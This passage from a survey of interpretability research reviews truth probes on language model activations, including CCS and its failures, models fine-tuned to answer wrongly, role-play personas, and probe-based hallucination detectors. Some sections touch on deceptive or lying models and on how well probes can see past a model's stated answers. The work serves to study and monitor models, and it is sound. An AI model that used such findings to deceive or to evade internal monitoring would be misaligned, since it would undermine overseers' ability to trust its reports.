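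The CCS test paired each sentence with its negation. The linear probes reached a very low loss, between 0.002 and 0.004, but were only 53–56% accurate, barely above the 50% minimum for CCS. So the probes had found something that flips when a sentence is negated, as the loss requires, but that has almost nothing to do with truth.

The probabilities from a CCS probe also can't serve as the model's degrees of belief. If a probe gives a statement 0.6 and its negation 0.4, the consistency term is zero and the confidence term is $0.4^2 = 0.16$. Moving the two numbers to 0.99 and 0.01 cuts the loss to 0.0001, so training pushes the probe towards certainty even if the model is unsure.

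Levinstein and Herrmann took activations from late layers, including the last one. A commenter on their post objected that middle layers represent abstract properties better, and reported that the best probe for Llama 3.3 70B was at layer 22 of 80. Bürger and colleagues later succeeded with negation at a middle layer of a different model, which supports the objection. The probes' failures therefore show that high accuracy on affirmative sentences was poor evidence of having found a representation of truth, but not that LLaMA 30B lacked one.

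### Four things a probe might read

Levinstein and Herrmann think a harder problem would remain even after adding negations to the training data, which is easy. Researchers can only label sentences whose truth is settled, and on those sentences truth coincides with many other properties, such as being commonly believed or appearing in textbooks. A probe that detected any of these properties would also score well. If some labels are wrong because people share a mistake, a probe for common belief would score higher than a probe for truth. The sentences on which these properties differ are often ones that nobody can label with confidence, such as "humans have free will".

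At least four candidates fit the usual training data: what is true in the world, what the model believes, what a speaker in the text would hold, and what people commonly say. They come apart only on particular kinds of statement:

| Statement | True in the world? | Does the model believe it? | Would the speaker hold it? | Do people commonly say it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes | No particular speaker | Yes |
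| A wrong atomic number that the model has learned | No | Yes | No particular speaker | No |
| Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, read by a model that knows better | No | No | No particular speaker | Yes |
| The Sun orbits the Earth, in the voice of a scholar in 1500 | No | No | Yes | No |

Some evidence already counts against the last candidate. Marks and Tegmark's probes worked on negated statements where the false version was the more probable text, and Zou and colleagues' reading vectors picked true answers over popular misconceptions more often than likelihood scoring did. Neither result provides much evidence on the second row of the table, which is needed to tell belief from truth, or the fourth, which is needed to tell belief from the opinion of whoever seems to be speaking.

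### What would make an internal state a belief?

Levinstein and Herrmann regard whether a language model has beliefs as an empirical question. Some critics hold that a model can't believe anything because all it does is predict the next word. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a system's goal with the means it uses to reach the goal. Natural selection favoured reproduction, not true beliefs, yet humans came to track the truth in some domains because doing so helped them reproduce. A model might likewise track truth because doing so helps it predict the next word.

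The usual ways of measuring a person's beliefs don't carry over, however. Economists can offer someone a dollar if it rains or a dollar if it snows and see which bet the person takes, but a language model can't collect the dollar and may not want it. Asking the model directly gets an answer that training has shaped. What researchers have instead is complete access to the model's internals, so Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose looking for an internal tag that marks sentences as true or false and that the model uses, together with other information, to decide what to output. They set out four criteria for such a tag, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

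| Criterion | Requirement | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is mostly right about plain facts the model should know | It marks "Paris is in France" as false |
| Coherence | Its verdicts are logically consistent and survive rewording | It accepts "the cup is to the right of the dog" but rejects "the dog is to the left of the cup" |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading it works for every subject | It works for the sizes of numbers but not for the locations of cities |
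| Use | The model relies on it as it would on a belief | Changing it leaves the model's behaviour as it was |

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy even though beliefs can be false. They compare identifying a model's beliefs to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. An interpreter has to start by assuming that the speaker is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining, and can only later discover the speaker's mistakes about subjects like monetary policy. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, but found reasonableness much harder to test and less useful for explaining why a model performs well.

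Testing the criterion of use requires an experiment. Suppose a model advises someone to take an umbrella into the rain. If a researcher shifts its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and the model then recommends a newspaper instead, the model was probably relying on that representation. The test is harder when the model's aims are unknown, because a deceptive model needs true beliefs as much as an honest one does but acts on them differently.

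Of the four criteria, probes best meet accuracy. The early methods failed badly on coherence. Herrmann and Levinstein report that SAPLMA's accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the data included negations. Bürger and colleagues fitted probes to affirmative and negated statements together, which largely fixes this problem for simple sentences. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested probes against all four criteria and found only moderate coherence.

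They also found that training on diverse data gives truth directions that are consistent across domains, which supports uniformity. But Azizian and colleagues found little transfer between tasks when models answered questions themselves, and a direction that works across domains can be a sum of separate ones. For Herrmann and Levinstein, a representation could still count as uniform if the truth of complicated sentences appeared in later layers, as Poulis and colleagues found, provided that researchers had a theory of where to look for each kind of sentence.

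Mendozza and Søgaard found that steering along probe directions reliably changed what models did. This effect is necessary to show that models use those directions, but it is fairly weak evidence. Marks and Tegmark could also shift a model's verdicts with a direction fitted to likely and unlikely text, so a model may respond to steering along a direction that it doesn't normally use for that purpose. Removing a direction and checking whether the behaviour disappears tests more directly what the model relies on.

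Even a representation that met all four criteria might not be the model's own belief. In ordinary factual text, a representation of what a well-informed speaker would believe could also be accurate, coherent, uniform and useful for predicting the next word. To rule out this possibility, researchers have to use text that includes a speaker whose opinions differ from the facts.

### Any yes-or-no feature can satisfy the CCS loss

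CCS relies on coherence alone, and Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved how little that pins down. Take a feature of the question that has nothing to do with its answer, such as whether it has an even number of letters. Imagine a probe that gives $p^+ = 1$ and $p^- = 0$ whenever the number is even. Its loss is

$$L = [1 - (1 - 0)]^2 + \min(1, 0)^2 = 0$$

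When the number is odd, the probe gives $p^+ = 0$ and $p^- = 1$, and the loss is again zero:

$$L = [0 - (1 - 1)]^2 + \min(0, 1)^2 = 0$$

This probe has a loss of zero, the lowest possible, but it outputs "yes" for "Are cats mammals?", which has 14 letters, and "no" for "Is Paris in France?", which has 15. The same construction works for any yes-or-no feature of the questions. A real probe's probabilities never quite reach 0 or 1, but its loss can get arbitrarily close to zero.

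Their other theorem covers probes with less extreme probabilities. For any probe and any chosen set of answers, there is another probe with the same loss that gives those answers. (The proof uses a slightly corrected loss, because the original favours low probabilities.) Something like this must hold because, as with the sign problem, swapping a pair's two probabilities reverses the answer without changing the loss. The loss doesn't require all the pairs to be swapped together, so a researcher could reverse the answers to any selection of questions and keep the same loss.

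These proofs establish only that such probes exist. A linear probe may be unable to compute whether a question has an even number of letters, because the activations may not contain that information in an accessible form. Which feature CCS finds in practice depends on what is prominent in the activations, on the prompt and on the probe's random starting point. The CCS loss does not favour knowledge over other features, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments to test which features the method finds.

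### Bananas, sheds and Alice's opinion

They started with film reviews, which the probe should sort into positive and negative, and added "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. On activations from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. Two other label-free methods, principal components and clustering, now mostly sorted the prompts by the added word. The results of CCS varied with its starting point, and many of the 50 runs perfectly separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts.

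Real datasets rarely contain anything so arbitrary, so another experiment added an opinion to the prompts. Each prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, then gave her opinion, chosen at random, on whether the review was positive or negative. The label-free methods predicted Alice's opinion well and the actual sentiment poorly. For a version of T5 tuned to follow instructions, a similarly clear result required repeating her opinion several times.

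Farquhar and colleagues point out a simpler explanation for this result, which looks like a probe reading a speaker's belief. Each prompt ends with "positive" or "negative", so the probe may only detect whether that last word matches the one in Alice's opinion.

A third version avoids the matching words. The prompt showed Alice sorting texts by topic. She was correct except when the topic was a company, which she always got wrong because she dislikes capitalism. The prompt did not include her opinion on the final text. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS runs predicted the wrong answer Alice would give. They did well on other topics, so the probes had not failed altogether. This is better evidence that CCS can pick up what a character would say, but the result is less general, because principal components and clustering mostly still gave the correct topic.

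Ordinary prompt wording also mattered. On TruthfulQA, accuracy with Chinchilla improved when the prompt asked for literal answers free of common myths, whether or not it included a fictional professor. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method that detected knowledge shouldn't depend on such instructions. The instructions may have changed which kind of speaker the model was imitating, but in that case the method was detecting that speaker's views.

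Logistic regression trained with labels worked well in all these experiments, so the inserted distractions are mainly a problem for methods without labels. But people have to supply the labels, and Farquhar and colleagues note that no well-defined procedure exists for labelling what a model knows, as opposed to what people think it knows.

Burns hoped that only a few features in a model would behave like truth, so that researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people. Each set of beliefs may be about as consistent as the model's own, so adding more consistency requirements to the loss may not exclude them.

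### Models trained to answer wrongly

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, by Alex Mallen, Nora Belrose and two colleagues, provides the best evidence that probes can detect the correct answer even when a model is giving a speaker's wrong one. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 models that answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and make a systematic mistake when the name is "Bob". In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he would reject 37 + 15 = 52 and accept 37 + 15 = 62.

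The researchers trained linear probes only on prompts with Alice's name, where the correct answer is also the model's upcoming output, so a probe could learn to predict either one. They then tested the probes on prompts with Bob's name, where a probe that had learned to predict the output would give Bob's wrong answers.

In the middle layers, the probes mostly gave the correct answers. To measure this, the researchers set a floor and a ceiling and computed how much of the gap between them a probe recovered:

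$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct labels with Alice's name in the prompt, and the floor is that of a probe trained on Bob's labels with his name in the prompt. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap between them. In a harder test, the researchers trained probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. The floor there averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87, and the same method recovered 75% of the gap, for an AUROC of about 0.79. This test matters for alignment because people would be able to label only the easy questions.

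The probes behaved less predictably in later layers. The researchers therefore suggest using the earliest layer at which a probe does nearly as well on its own training distribution as it does at the best layer. This method needs no examples of wrong output.

CCS recovered 54% of the gap on Bob's hard questions when it was trained only on Alice's easy ones. When it was trained on an unlabeled mixture of Alice's and Bob's prompts, it recovered only 15%. We would expect this drop from Farquhar and colleagues' argument, since the mixture contains another prominent feature for CCS to find. Recovery with principal components fell less, from 54% to 36%.

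The models were also easier to study than a deceptive model would be, because fine-tuning had explicitly taught them the correct answers and a simple signal for when to give wrong ones. Alice's answers were always correct, so a probe that detected what Alice would say, whatever name was in the prompt, would score the same as one that detected the model's belief. Probes trained on Bob's wrong labels didn't follow the model's output either when the researchers applied them to Alice's prompts. The models may therefore represent both answers under either name, in which case a probe's training labels determine which one it finds.

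Fine-tuning can also change what a model believes. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found that models trained to lie often can't be shown to believe the opposite of what they say. In the quirky models, at least, a probe could still recover the correct answers. A probe trained with correct labels on Bob's hard prompts had an AUROC of 0.862, almost the same as the 0.867 on Alice's.

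### A scholar in the year 1500

Role-play can make a model speak as someone with different beliefs, without any fine-tuning. In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* (November 2026), Ghosh asked models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families to act as a European scholar living in 1500. In this role, the models affirmed 41–89% of falsehoods that people believed at the time, compared with 3–6% without it. Truth probe readings on these statements also moved towards "true".

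If the probes read the models' own beliefs, their readings should have stayed the same unless the role changed those beliefs. The readings did change, which suggests that the probes respond at least partly to what the persona would believe. Ghosh then removed the truth directions to see whether the models' answers depended on them. This reduced the persona's effect on the answers by only 0% to 13%. If the role had raised the share of falsehoods a model affirmed from 5% to 65%, a 13% reduction in that effect would still leave the share at about 57%. The readings of a probe placed where the model gives its answer had a correlation of 0.82 to 0.94 with the answers, but the probe's direction accounted for only 1% to 18% of the persona's effect.

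The readings change as a speaker's opinion would, but the speaker's answers hardly depend on them. The small effects of the removal would be unsurprising if the readings had stayed at "false", because a model playing a scholar shouldn't use its own view of the solar system to answer. On this behaviour, the directions fail Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use under either interpretation.

The experiment is at an early stage. Ghosh presents it in a short forum post with public code, and is fairly confident of the effect in at least four model families but less certain of the mechanism. All the probes were linear, and the removal may have left usable copies of the same information along other directions. Ying and colleagues deleted one truth direction after another and kept finding more. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a single steering vector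 that made a model perform four different tasks at four different strengths, which suggests that models can process a direction in highly nonlinear ways. Removing a direction may therefore fail to remove the concept that a researcher associates with it.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) used a stricter comparison. For 15 historical personas, it paired each falsehood that people in the persona's era believed with a falsehood on the same topic that they did not believe. In Llama 3.3 70B, the truth probe scored the believed falsehoods somewhat higher than the others, but the scores stayed close. The persona therefore affected the probe's scores selectively, but it didn't make the era's beliefs look true. This is compatible with Ghosh's result, since a score can move towards "true" and still end up on the false side.

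A persona might also distort the probe itself. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* found that models encode traits such as assertiveness differently depending on the persona they adopt, so a probe fitted to the default assistant may work less well under another persona. This seems less likely to explain the results for the historical personas. According to a post on the historical-persona study, *When role playing do models believe what they say*, truth probes retrained under the personas stayed geometrically close to the original. A separate probe that distinguished the era's beliefs from the matched falsehoods was nearly at right angles to the truth probe, so the truth probe wasn't simply tracking what the persona would say. However, role-play did disrupt a truth probe in Ying and colleagues' test with a speaker whom the user expects to be dishonest.

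How deeply a model takes on the persona also seems to matter. The same study challenged models on their claims and recorded how often they defended them. Models fine-tuned on a persona defended true statements from the era 64.9% of the time, but the era's falsehoods only 14.2% of the time and the matched falsehoods 0.5% of the time. Open Character Training, a more intensive method, raised the rate for the era's falsehoods to 62% in Llama 3.3 70B, against 13.5% for the matched ones. A model that drops a claim when challenged was probably acting, but it is harder to say that of a model that keeps defending the claim. There may be no sharp line between playing a speaker and sharing the speaker's beliefs, so we can't expect a probe to find one.

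The experiments with quirky models and historical personas cannot separate what a model believes from what is true, because the model's beliefs in both cases are very likely true. The quirky models had learned the correct answers, and a current model has almost certainly learned that the Earth orbits the Sun. Separating belief from truth would require statements about which the model's belief is false. These are hard to collect because researchers first need independent evidence of what the model believes.

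### What Tarski's theorem rules out

There is also a logical objection to the idea that a probe could read truth itself. Jansma (2026), in *Truth is not a direction*, bases it on a theorem of the logician Alfred Tarski, which holds that no sufficiently expressive language can contain a complete truth predicate for its own sentences. English can describe a truth probe, so one can feed the probe this sentence:

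> The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE.

The sentence is false if the probe outputs "true" and true if it outputs "false", so the probe is wrong either way. The argument applies to any probe, linear or not, if the language is rich enough to describe the probe and its outputs.

Intermediate scores help only a little. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and negating a sentence turns a score of $x$ into $1 - x$. "This sentence is not true" then needs a score that satisfies $x = 1 - x$, so it can consistently receive 0.5. But "This sentence has a truth score below 0.5" brings the problem back, because it is false if its score is 0.5 or more and true if its score is lower. Sentences with such sharp cut-offs could be banned, but then the language could no longer express everything that English can.

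Jansma tried the attack on a small probe for the model Qwen3.5-4B. After training on 120 sentences, the probe classified 94% of 36 new ones correctly, and its only mistakes were on arithmetic. Its scores for the paradoxical sentences were erratic. It scored "This sentence is written in English" accurately, so self-reference alone doesn't explain the erratic scores. These results illustrate the argument but don't strengthen it, because the logic guarantees an error whatever the score is.

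The argument rules out a probe that is right about every sentence, but leaves open whether a probe can be right about "Paris is in France", which doesn't mention the probe and is true whatever the probe's verdict. Alan Turing used a similar argument to prove that no program can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop, yet programmers can still show that many particular programs do. Jansma accepts that truth probes work surprisingly well in simple cases and denies only that they can be truth oracles.

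The paradox also disappears if the probe is supposed to read belief. Suppose a perfect belief probe outputs "true" whenever the model represents a sentence as true, and "false" otherwise. The model is given the sentence "The belief probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE". If the model represents the sentence as true, the probe outputs "true", which makes the sentence false. If the model doesn't represent it as true, the probe outputs "false", which makes the sentence true. The model is mistaken in the first case and fails to recognise a true sentence in the second, but the probe's output is correct in both.

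## How did truth probes become hallucination detectors?

A probe can flag wrong answers without detecting what the model believes, and for many machine learning researchers that was enough. They still trained small classifiers on the model's activations, as in the earlier work. But while a truth probe learns from statements that somebody else wrote, labelled true or false, their accuracy probes learned from the model's own answers, labelled correct or incorrect.

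### A label for the model's own answers

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) set out the newer task in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. They ask a model a question such as "What is the capital of Connecticut?", let it answer in its own words, and compare the result with the reference answer, "Hartford". They label the answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. They leave out refusals, then train a linear probe to predict the label from a single activation. They count any error as a hallucination, including biased answers and failures of common sense.

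This label does not depend on what the model believed. A lie, an honest error and a wrong guess all get a 0, and a lucky guess gets a 1. A probe trained on such labels can use anything that predicts mistakes, such as an obscure name in the question.

Papers on hallucination detectors cite the truth probes as earlier work on the same problem. *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (Park, Du and colleagues, 2025) lists Burns and colleagues, Azaria and Mitchell, and Marks and Tegmark among those who used activations to identify hallucinations, although Marks and Tegmark's models only read statements and never answered questions. *HaloScope* (Du, Xiao and Li, 2024) contrasts its method with Zou and colleagues' single direction and with the labelled data used by Li and colleagues and by Azaria and Mitchell. *INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) takes from Azaria and Mitchell a premise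 about meaning rather than truth, namely that activations hold the condensed meaning of a whole sentence.

Hallucination detectors also grew out of work on predicting errors in a model's own answers, which some researchers were doing before most of the truth probes appeared. Orgad and colleagues sort earlier probes by whether the model had generated the text. They put a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues, on whether models know what they know, in the group that used model-generated text, and the four truth-probe papers by Burns, Azaria, Marks, Li and their colleagues in the other group.

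To test how much the choice of training text matters, Du and colleagues trained contrast-consistent search (CCS) once on answers written by people and once on answers from the model under test. Using the model's answers raised the AUROC from 0.61 to 0.68 on TruthfulQA with the chat version of Llama 2 7B. The AUROC rose in seven of the eight combinations of two models and four datasets, though in several of them it stayed close to chance.

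### How far sampled answers spread

Chen and colleagues' detector needs no labels for training. Their idea is that a model that knows an answer will keep giving the same one. They sample ten answers to a question and save the activation at the last token of each, from the middle layer. They then compute a matrix $\Sigma$ of how the ten activations vary together, and summarise it in a number called EigenScore:

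$$E = \frac{1}{K}\log\det(\Sigma + \alpha I) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\lambda_i$$

Here $K$ is the number of answers, $\alpha$ is a small constant that keeps the determinant above zero, and the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $\Sigma + \alpha I$. For example, if there are two answers, each with a variance of 1, and their activations have a correlation of 0.99, the eigenvalues are 1.99 and 0.01 (ignoring $\alpha$), and the score is $(0.69 - 4.61)/2 = -1.96$. If the activations are uncorrelated, both eigenvalues are 1 and the score is 0. A higher score means the answers differ more, which Chen and colleagues treat as a sign of hallucination.

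EigenScore uses labels only for testing. An answer counts as correct if its wording overlaps enough with the reference answer or, in a second version of the test, if its meaning is close enough. EigenScore beat a simpler measure of word overlap between the sampled answers by up to 5.6 points of AUROC on CoQA and 8.9 points on SQuAD, both reading-comprehension datasets. On TriviaQA, where most answers are one or two words long, it did worse than perplexity, which measures how improbable the model's words are according to the probabilities it assigned them.

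Like other measures of uncertainty, EigenScore is likely to miss a wrong answer that the model gives every time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and try to reduce it by clipping the most extreme activation values in the second-to-last layer while the model answers. They suspect that these values make the model overconfident.

EigenScore did badly on TruthfulQA in later comparisons. With Llama 3.1 8B, Park and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.69 on TriviaQA but only 0.45 on TruthfulQA, slightly worse than guessing. This fits the idea that the method misses consistent errors, since TruthfulQA is built around misconceptions that a model may well repeat in every sample. Answers to its questions are also longer, so they can vary in wording without varying in content.

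### Detectors that need few labels

Checking thousands of answers by hand is expensive, and Du and colleagues designed HaloScope to learn from answers that nobody has checked. They take the activation at the end of each answer, subtract the average over all the answers, and find the direction $v$ along which the results vary most. They assume that most of the answers are true and that hallucinations tend to lie unusually far from the centre. Each answer then gets a score

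$$\zeta = (f \cdot v)^2$$

where $f$ is its activation minus the average. The full method adds up scores from several directions and gives the stronger ones more weight. Du and colleagues provisionally label answers above a cut-off as hallucinated and the others as true, then train a small neural network on these labels to judge new answers.

Squaring gives answers at 3 and −3 the same score, 9. Hallucinations can therefore lie at either end of $v$, with true answers in the middle, so $v$ is not a truth direction. The provisional label depends on how far an answer is from the typical one, so it should work less well for a model that is usually wrong.

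On TruthfulQA, HaloScope reached an AUROC of 0.786 with Llama 2 7B, close to the 0.810 of a classifier trained on correct labels. HaloScope does use some labels indirectly, because Du and colleagues chose the layer, the number of directions and the cut-off using 100 questions with reference answers.

Li and colleagues had steered a model toward truthful answers by adding a vector to its activations. Park and colleagues adapted steering to detect hallucinations. After the model finishes an answer, their method runs the answer through the model with a learned vector, the Truthfulness Separator Vector (TSV), added to every token's activation at one layer. Training adjusts the vector until the final activations of true answers gather around one point and those of hallucinated answers around another. A new answer's score depends on which point its final activation is closer to. Removing the vector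 returns the model to normal, so the method doesn't affect what the model writes.

They start with 32 labelled answers for TruthfulQA, or 64 for other datasets. They assign provisional labels to unlabelled answers so that the share of hallucinations matches the share in the labelled set. They add the 128 answers whose labels look most reliable and train again. On TruthfulQA, about 95% of these 128 labels were right. Like Du and colleagues, they also set aside 100 questions for validation.

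The table gives some of their results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Labelled training answers | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | SciQ | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | None | 0.453 | 0.691 | 0.596 | 0.567 |
| CCS | None | 0.664 | 0.601 | 0.771 | 0.626 |
| HaloScope | None | 0.706 | 0.762 | 0.761 | 0.627 |
| SAPLMA | All | 0.782 | 0.837 | 0.773 | 0.628 |
| TSV | 32 or 64 | 0.842 | 0.840 | 0.858 | 0.761 |
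| TSV | All | 0.855 | 0.872 | 0.886 | 0.780 |

Without the vector, Park and colleagues' procedure reached an AUROC of only 0.52 on TruthfulQA. The unmodified activations still contain useful information, since Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, SAPLMA, reached 0.782 when trained with every answer labelled. The vector seems to make that information easier to extract from a few examples.

HaloScope and TSV both label test answers using a learned measure of similarity between the model's answer and a reference answer. Answers that score above 0.5 count as truthful, so a correct answer phrased very differently from the reference could count as a hallucination. Park and colleagues repeated their tests with GPT-4o as the judge and report that the method still performed well.

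### The signal at the exact answer

Most earlier probes used the last token of an answer. That is a natural choice for a short statement, but chat models often generate more text after the answer. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", only the word "Hartford" determines whether the answer is right. Orgad and colleagues used another language model to find such words, which they call exact answer tokens, the tokens whose replacement would change whether the answer is correct.

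They tested four models from the Mistral and Llama 3 families on ten datasets and trained probes at every layer and many token positions. These are some of the AUROCs for Mistral-7b-instruct. Winobias tests whether gender stereotypes mislead a model about who a pronoun refers to.

| Source of the score | TriviaQA | Winobias | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
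| Probe at the last token of the answer | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Least likely token of the exact answer, without a probe | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |

Orgad and colleagues found that the truthfulness signal is strong at the end of the question, weakens as the model starts to write, peaks at the exact answer, and rises a little again at the end of the response. This pattern held across nearly all the models and datasets they tested.

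The probe in the first row uses the activation at the end of the question, when there is no answer yet whose truth it could detect. Orgad and colleagues suggest that this activation encodes the model's general ability to answer the question. On TriviaQA, a probe at this position predicted errors better than one at the last token of the finished answer. So an accuracy probe can do fairly well by separating easy questions from hard ones. The further gain from probing at the exact answer must come from what the model has written.

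In *HalluTracer*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a detector that runs before the model starts to answer. They train a probe at every layer on the last token of the prompt and average the outputs. Across six models and four benchmarks, the detector had the highest AUROC of the methods they compared in 23 of 24 combinations. On three of the benchmarks, including Azaria and Mitchell's sentences, the prompt contains a statement that the probe can assess, and the label records whether that statement is true. On TruthfulQA, the prompt contains only a question, so the probe can only forecast whether the model's answer will contain an error. The label there records whether GPT-5.4 finds a factual error in that answer. Guo and colleagues call both tasks truthfulness prediction.

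### Transfer between kinds of question

Orgad and colleagues then trained a probe on each of their ten datasets and tested it on the other nine. They scored the probes generously, counting an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7 on the grounds that a probe with reversed predictions has still detected a signal. Most AUROCs were above 0.5, but the generous scoring makes this weaker evidence for a general truth direction than it first appears.

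They also compared each transferred probe with the simple method in the last row of the table, which uses only the probability of the answer's least likely token. The probes rarely did better, so much of the apparent transfer could come from the model's confidence, which can be measured from its output probabilities without a probe.

Some probes did transfer beyond this baseline, mainly between datasets that call for similar skills. Probes for factual recall worked on other factual questions, and probes for common-sense reasoning worked on other common-sense questions. This may explain why Park and colleagues and Du and colleagues report good transfer. For example, a TSV fitted to TruthfulQA had an AUROC of 0.798 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.840 for one fitted to TriviaQA itself, and both datasets consist largely of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models encode truthfulness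 in many skill-specific ways, and Azizian and colleagues reached the same conclusion a year later. As with that later study, though, the accuracy probes may be picking up signs of error that differ between skills.

### When the model has the right answer but writes a wrong one

A single wrong answer says little about what a model knows, so Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and sorted the questions by the pattern. On some questions the model repeated one wrong answer at least half the time. On others it alternated between a right and a wrong answer, or gave more than ten different answers. They then trained probes to recognise each pattern from the activations of a single answer:

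| Pattern over 30 answers | AUROC, range over four models |
|---|---|
| Refuses at least half the time | 0.85–0.88 |
| Right at least half the time | 0.81–0.88 |
| Same wrong answer at least half the time | 0.59–0.67 |
| One right and one wrong answer, about equally often | 0.61–0.68 |
| More than ten different answers | 0.84–0.90 |

Probes easily detect when a model's answers to a question vary. They are much worse at detecting when it repeats the same wrong answer, which is the pattern one would expect from an honest error.

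The last experiment used an accuracy probe to choose, from the 30 answers, the one it scored as most likely to be correct. It compared this choice with the model's default answer, a random pick and a majority vote. The probe raised accuracy on all three datasets. The gain was small where the model was mostly right, but reached 30 to 40 points in some cases where the model was mostly wrong or its answers were split between two options.

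A majority vote always fails on questions where the model mostly repeats one wrong answer, so beating it there proves little. A random pick is a more informative baseline, because a probe can beat it only by detecting something that distinguishes the right answer from the others. Orgad and colleagues conclude that a model can encode the correct answer and still consistently write an incorrect one. They suggest that mechanisms favouring likely text may override those favouring truth.

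This is stronger evidence of a gap between activations and output than an accuracy score alone, because the question stays the same and only the answer varies. But the probe learned from correctness labels, and it judges a right answer only after the model has written it. Recognising a right answer is easier than producing one, for both models and people. The results also don't show that the wrong answers are lies, because a model that writes the right answer in one sample and a wrong one in the next may have no settled belief.

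### Flagging invented details in long answers

A short answer usually makes one claim, but a legal or medical answer can contain dozens, some right and some invented. In *Do Androids Know They’re Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues trained probes to find hallucinated passages in tasks where the model works from source material. The labels depend on whether a passage is faithful to that source. The probes were reliable on the task they were trained on, but they transferred poorly to other tasks and from errors inserted by hand to errors made by models.

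In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) instead check the text against facts about the world, and flag invented names, dates and citations token by token as the model writes. They chose entities rather than whole claims because an entity occupies specific tokens, while a claim can't be identified until the end of the sentence.

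To get labels, Obeso and colleagues prompted models for long answers full of specific details, on subjects such as famous people and court cases. Claude Sonnet 4 then marked the entities in each answer, searched the web for evidence, and labelled each entity as supported, not supported, or lacking sufficient information. The researchers counted the last two as hallucinated. In an answer about the US Supreme Court case *Riley v. California*, Llama 3.1 8B dated a shooting to April 13, 2010, while the sources gave August 2, 2009. It also wrote that police had seized a BlackBerry Curve 8330, while the sources mentioned a phone without naming the model. Both details count as hallucinated, though the second might be true. The labels record whether a web search supports a detail, so they only approximate truth.

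The labels are fairly noisy. A human annotator agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 entities. When Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in passages based on Wikipedia, the labeling process found 80.6% of them but also flagged 15.8% of the entities they had left unchanged.

The probe is linear and gives every token a score. In a phrase such as "born in 2002", only the last digits may be wrong, so training the probe to flag the whole phrase would blur the signal. Obeso and colleagues gradually shift the training towards the highest-scoring token in each entity. An invented entity then needs only one token with a high score, while every token of a supported entity needs a low one. They also trained a stronger version with adapters, small sets of extra weights that change the model's earlier layers. They compared both with semantic entropy, which measures how widely a model's sampled answers spread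 over different meanings. The AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B were:

| Test set | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH (mathematical reasoning) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Obeso and colleagues highlight the comparison in the first row, 0.90 against 0.71, but the 0.90 comes from the version that alters the model. Adapters trained with no penalty for changing the output of Llama 3.1 8B lowered its accuracy on MMLU exam questions from 70.9% to 63.4%. Adding a penalty prevented this drop and still gave an AUROC of 0.89. Semantic entropy was also at a disadvantage, because it is not trained on labels and Obeso and colleagues had to adapt it from short answers to long ones. With the 8B model, it scored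 slightly higher than the linear probe on MATH, 0.852 to 0.845.

Despite its high AUROC, the detector isn't yet reliable enough to deploy. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of supported entities, the best version catches about 70% of the invented ones. Obeso and colleagues also used the probe to stop a model mid-answer and make it say that it didn't know. When this reduced hallucinations by a meaningful amount, the model also lost about half of its correct answers.

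Of the tests Obeso and colleagues ran, the cross-model ones are the most relevant to whether the probes detect belief. They trained adapter probes on five models and used each to judge text that the other four had written. The AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on text from the probe's own model. But a model reading another model's text has no access to the writer's activations, so its probe can't detect a conflict between what the writer believed and what it asserted. The probe must rely on what the reading model represents about the text, such as whether a name fits the facts it has learned. Obeso and colleagues suspect that small models judge the output of larger ones less well because they lack the knowledge to confirm it. If so, the detector's task is closer to checking text against the reading model's knowledge than to detecting lies.

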